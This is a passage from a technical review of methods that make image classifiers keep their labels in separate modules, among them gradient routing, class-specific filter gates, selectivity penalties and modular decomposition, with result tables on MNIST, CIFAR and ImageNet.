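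Rossigneux and Haroun varied the number of modules from 4 to 16 but didn't gradually change the strength of the connections between them. No one seems to have run an equivalent of Béna and Goodman's experiment on a large image classifier yet. It would need networks with the same modules but different numbers of connections between them, and a removal test for every label at each number of connections.

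## Training that assigns labels to modules

Competition between modules encourages them to specialise but doesn't determine which module gets which labels. Other methods build the labels into the training rule. A researcher can assign certain neurons to ships in advance, or add a penalty whenever pictures of ships and trucks activate the same neurons. These methods can separate classes strongly, though often in only part of the network, and they sometimes reduce accuracy.

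### Masking the updates

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which neurons learn from which pictures. Training normally works out how much each weight contributed to an error by passing a signal, the gradient, backwards through the network. Gradient routing blocks this signal at chosen neurons, depending on the picture's label. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A for ships and B for trucks:

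1. Run a picture of a ship through the network in the usual way. Both neurons contribute to the answer.
2. Compare the answer with the correct label and pass the gradient backwards.
3. Multiply the gradient by 1 at neuron A and by 0 at neuron B.
4. Update the weights. Those leading into A change, and those leading into B don't.

For a truck, the two multipliers swap places.

This doesn't completely separate the labels. B can still respond to a ship that resembles a truck, and later layers can learn to use that response. The layers before A and B also learn from every picture, because the gradient reaches them through whichever neuron is open.

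Cloud and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with an autoencoder rather than a classifier. The autoencoder compresses each picture into 32 numbers, called an encoding, and then tries to redraw the picture from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the encoding and 5 to 9 to the other. They also penalized large values in the encoding and correlations between its halves. When the picture is a 3, the routing keeps errors in the redrawn picture from training the second half, but the penalties still apply and push that half's output toward zero.

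To see what the second half contained, they trained a separate decoder to redraw every digit from those 16 numbers alone, without letting this training affect the encoding. The table gives the average error per pixel over 20 runs.

| How the encoding was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
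| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, using only pictures of 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and penalties, the decoder drew nearly the same shape for every image of a digit from 0 to 4, so the second half retained little information about those digits. Routing alone didn't produce a split. The second half was useless even for its own digits, except in a variant with separate decoders for the two sets of digits, where it was useful for all ten.

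The last row shows that the digits have a lot in common, because an encoding never trained on the digits 0 to 4 could still reproduce them as well as the digits it was trained on. Cloud and colleagues call separating the digits "unnatural" and say it took a specific setup and heavy penalties.

They also applied the method to a 34-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-100's 100 labels, routing half of the labels to each half of the channels in the last convolutional layer. The labels separated clearly, but accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that the drop came from the routing rather than from the penalty on large values.

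They tested deletion on a language model, but didn't remove either half of the classifier to see which labels lost accuracy. They routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers and then deleted those neurons. The model's loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web pages. After a little retraining, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary pages, even though the retraining included two virology texts. The neurons did hold something specific to virology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

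### Gates between filters and labels

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use training to determine which filters go to which label. They add a table of gates to the last convolutional layer, with one number between 0 and 1 for each filter-label pair. In some training epochs, the program multiplies each filter's output by its gate for the picture's true label. If a filter's gate is 1 for "ship" and 0 for every other label, its output passes only when the picture shows a ship.

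Training adjusts the gates along with the weights and adds a penalty if the sum of the gates is too high. It also rescales each filter's gates so that the largest is always 1, which keeps every filter open to at least one label.

Training only with gates would make the task too easy, because the open filters reveal the image's class. A filter that responded to every picture would look like a perfect ship detector if the program opened it only for ships. For CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues therefore trained without gates in two epochs out of three, and they always tested the network without gates.

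The study measured the association between filters and labels by mutual information, which is how much a filter's average output reveals about whether a picture has a given label. It took each filter's highest value for any label and averaged these values across filters. With ten equally common labels, the maximum possible average is about 0.325.

| CIFAR-10, 64 filters | With gates | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
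| Accuracy | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Filter–label association | 0.160 | 0.112 |

The association between filters and labels rose from about a third of the maximum to about half, with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, however, the gates lowered accuracy from 69.8 to 67.8 percent. The association stayed well below the maximum even though the gates were as sparse as the method allows, with each filter assigned to exactly one label. So the filters followed their assignments only partly, and many must still have responded to other labels.

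When Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to "plane", the network could no longer recognize planes. An ordinary network could still recognize planes after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to them. Liang and colleagues discuss only the labels whose filters they removed, so it is less clear how much the removal impaired recognition of other labels.

### The price of selective neurons

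In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether it helps a network to have neurons that favour one label. Their selectivity index compares a neuron's average output for its favourite label with its average output for all the others:

selectivity = (favourite − others) ÷ (favourite + others)

A neuron whose activation averages 3 for ships and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. A neuron that responds only to ships scores 1, and one that responds equally to all labels scores 0. The researchers added the network's average selectivity to the training loss, with a multiplier that could reward or penalize it, and trained 20 networks at each multiplier value.

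Lowering selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity was 0.22 without intervention. Reducing it by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 labels, lowering selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent.

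Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, even with the weakest reward tested. In the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy had fallen by 5 points at a reward strength where most neurons still responded to over 80 percent of pictures. Stronger rewards also left many neurons in this network permanently silent, but preventing this did not restore accuracy.

The penalty could have just moved selectivity from single neurons into mixtures of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that their selectivity fell too, so the penalty had not merely moved it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective mixtures stayed about as selective as before. This makes sense, because a network has to distinguish the labels somewhere before its output.

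These results suggest that separating labels neuron by neuron lowers accuracy, and that ordinary networks are already about as selective as they can be without such a loss. Yet Liang and colleagues, also using a 20-layer network, strengthened the link between filters and labels on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

One possible explanation is that they changed only the last convolutional layer, although Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied their reward to just the last three. Another is that the two measures can give different results. A neuron that outputs exactly 3 for every ship and exactly 1 for every other picture identifies ships perfectly. If its outputs varied widely around the same averages, its selectivity would be the same, but its output would be a much less reliable guide to the label. The gates may therefore have made filters more reliable rather than more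 selective. Calculating the selectivity index for the gated network would help settle this.

### Cutting a trained classifier into modules

If a classifier had one module per label, software engineers could reuse the module for "ship" in another classifier, or replace a faulty module, without retraining the whole network. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) gives the example of Google's photo app, which labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google stopped the offensive labelling by suppressing the gorilla label and similar ones, without repairing the classifier.

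Their method cuts up a network after ordinary training. To make the module for ships:

1. Run training pictures of ships through the network, and remove every neuron that never gives a positive output.
2. Run an equal number of pictures with other labels, and restore some of the removed neurons, so that the module can also recognize what isn't a ship.
3. Merge the nine other outputs into a single "not a ship" output by averaging their weights.
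4. Remove neurons that now contribute only to the "not a ship" output.

Ten such modules can then vote on each picture. Pan and Rajan tested this on three CIFAR-10 networks of different depths. They report each module's Jaccard index with the whole network, roughly the share of the network that the module keeps.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy before | Accuracy of ten modules | Share kept by each module |
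|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-32 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-56 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 0.41 |

The modules that preserved accuracy best were also the largest. The ResNet-20 modules overlap heavily, since two modules that each contain three quarters of a network must share at least half of it. Pan and Rajan's earlier method (2020) worked only on fully connected networks, and its modules kept about 76 percent of the weights.

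*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) describes two later methods that search for smaller modules. CNNSplitter uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate modules, and GradSplitter uses gradients to adjust the selection. Both still work with a network that was not trained to keep its labels separate.

### Cohesion and coupling

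Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, add the goal of separation to the training itself. They borrow two terms from software design, where good modules have high cohesion and low coupling, and define both with the Jaccard index:

- **Cohesion** is the average overlap between the sets of filters that the network uses for different pictures with the same label. If one ship uses filters 1, 2 and 3 and another uses 1, 2, 3 and 4, their overlap is 3/4.
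- **Coupling** is the average overlap between the modules for different labels. If the ship module has filters 1, 2 and 3 and the truck module has 3, 4 and 5, their coupling is 1/5.

A small network added to each convolutional layer uses the layer's input to compute a value from 0 to 1 for each filter, and the filter's output is multiplied by that value. A value of 0 switches the filter off for that picture. The training loss is lower when pictures with the same label get similar sets of values and pictures with different labels get different sets. After training, a label's module consists of the filters that were on for more than 90 percent of its training pictures.

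The next table compares this method with CNNSplitter on CIFAR-10. The last column is the coupling expected by chance between modules of the same size, calculated as p/(2 − p).

| Network | Method | Accuracy lost | Filters kept per module | Coupling | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN | CNNSplitter | 3.7 points | 62% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| SimCNN | While training | 0.9 points | 12% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
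| ResCNN | CNNSplitter | 4.8 points | 58% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ResCNN | While training | 0.6 points | 22% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| VGG16 | While training | 1.4 points | 17% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ResNet18 | While training | 1.8 points | 25% | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Separating the labels during training produces much smaller modules and reduces accuracy less, though it roughly doubles the training time. But the modules still share more filters than chance would predict. In VGG16, the ten modules together use 94 percent of the filters, and each filter in use belongs to an average of 1.8 modules.

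Cohesion was above 0.84 for both methods, but high cohesion by itself is not very informative. An ordinary network uses most of its filters for every picture, so pictures with the same label are bound to use similar sets of filters.

Qi and colleagues retrain the modules briefly before reusing them, which can hide defects. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, tested the modules without retraining. They combined VGG16 modules into classifiers for every possible set of two or more CIFAR-10 labels. The classifiers averaged 47.9 percent accuracy, compared with 95.2 percent for an ordinary network. A likely reason is that the finished modules lack the small extra networks that adjusted every filter's strength for each picture during training and may have done part of the recognition themselves.

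Ngo and colleagues counted weights as well as filters. Each module kept 52 percent of VGG16's weights, because the method copies all the fully connected layers into every module.

### Separating the activity directly

Ngo and colleagues' method, MODA, adds three terms to the loss, without using extra networks. The terms reward similar activity for pictures with the same label, different activity for pictures with different labels, and low activity overall. A neuron joins a label's module if it is active for at least 90 percent of that label's training pictures. Training takes about a third longer than usual.

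The CIFAR-10 results are averages of five runs. Ngo and colleagues measure overlap as the fraction of the network's weights that two modules share. The last column gives this overlap as an approximate Jaccard index.

| Network | Accuracy lost in training | Module size | Overlap | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.8 points | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| ResNet18 | 2.4 points | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.51 |
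| MobileNet | 0.1 points | 8.9% | 4.4% | 0.33 |

The 1.4 percent overlap is about half of a VGG16 module. The sharing is concentrated near the input, so the modules are something like ten branches from a common trunk. In each of VGG16's first three convolutional layers, two modules typically share more than 99 percent of the layer's weights, while in each of the last three they share less than 0.15 percent.

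The separation also depends heavily on the network and the data. When Ngo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet labels, either randomly chosen or all dog breeds, each module kept about 98 percent of the weights, and the modules were nearly identical. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network, but with so little separation, this result does not show whether separating modules lowers accuracy. VGG16 modules stayed below 9 percent of the network on the same images, but any two shared most of their weights.

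### Removing one label

The methods differ in how far they separate labels, how much accuracy they lose, and whether the network can still predict the other labels after a module is removed.

| Method | Separation | Accuracy lost | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, CIFAR-100 | Two halves of one layer | Significant | Not tested in the classifier |
| Gates, CIFAR-10 | Partial, in one layer | None | The removed label fails |
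| Pan and Rajan, CIFAR-10 | Modules of 41–75% of the network | 0.1–6.7 points | Remaining modules can be combined |
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Coupling of 0.14–0.28 | 0.6–1.8 points | Remaining labels need retraining |
| MODA, CIFAR-10 | Strong, but only in later layers | 0.1–2.4 points | Remaining labels keep their accuracy |

MODA has the best evidence on removing modules. Classifiers built from some of the VGG16 modules, without retraining, averaged 94.5 percent accuracy over all 1,013 possible sets of labels, less than one percentage point below the ordinary network. Leaving out the ship module, for example, therefore does little harm to accuracy on the other labels.

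Leaving out a module disrupts the network much less than an OFF test. Removing "ship", for example, deletes only the "ship" output and the neurons that no remaining module contains. An OFF test would switch off the entire ship module, including the shared early layers, and the network would almost certainly fail on every label.

Ngo and colleagues also tried replacing modules. They replaced a weak classifier's score for one label with a stronger network's score, then trained a small final layer to make the scores comparable. Accuracy on that label rose by an average of 10 points in one kind of weak classifier and 14 in another, and average accuracy on the other labels didn't fall. But all of the weak classifier's neurons stayed in place, so this doesn't test whether it processed its labels separately.

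Removing a neuron that clearly prefers one label may not reduce accuracy on that label. Leavitt and Morcos describe earlier work in which deleting selective neurons reduced accuracy on particular labels, but not always on the labels those neurons preferred.

### Separation on request

These networks separate their labels because their training rewards it. If a program assigns filters to planes, finding that those filters matter for planes mostly shows that the assignment worked. By contrast, the clusterability loss in Golechha and colleagues' work does not depend on labels, so class specialization in their clusters would have revealed something about how networks organize themselves.

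Comparisons with ordinary training suggest that it doesn't produce this separation on its own. Qi and colleagues tracked an ordinary VGG16 through 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The network used most of its filters for every picture, and the coupling between labels stayed high throughout. In the MNIST experiment, half of an ordinary encoding worked about equally well for both sets of digits.

Gradient routing also worked with divisions that a network seems unlikely to choose on its own. Cloud and colleagues separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, although the first group has no obvious visual feature that the second lacks, and they got similar errors with most of the other divisions they tried. They could also split the encoding into ten parts, one for each digit. If a method can impose almost any division, its success with one division is not evidence that the network already favoured it.

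At least on CIFAR-10, a network can keep its labels almost completely separate in its later layers and lose very little accuracy. This rules out the explanation that ordinary networks don't specialize because separating labels would make accurate classification impossible. As with the four CIFAR-10 clusters, it seems more likely that the usual classification loss doesn't reward giving each label its own part of the network.
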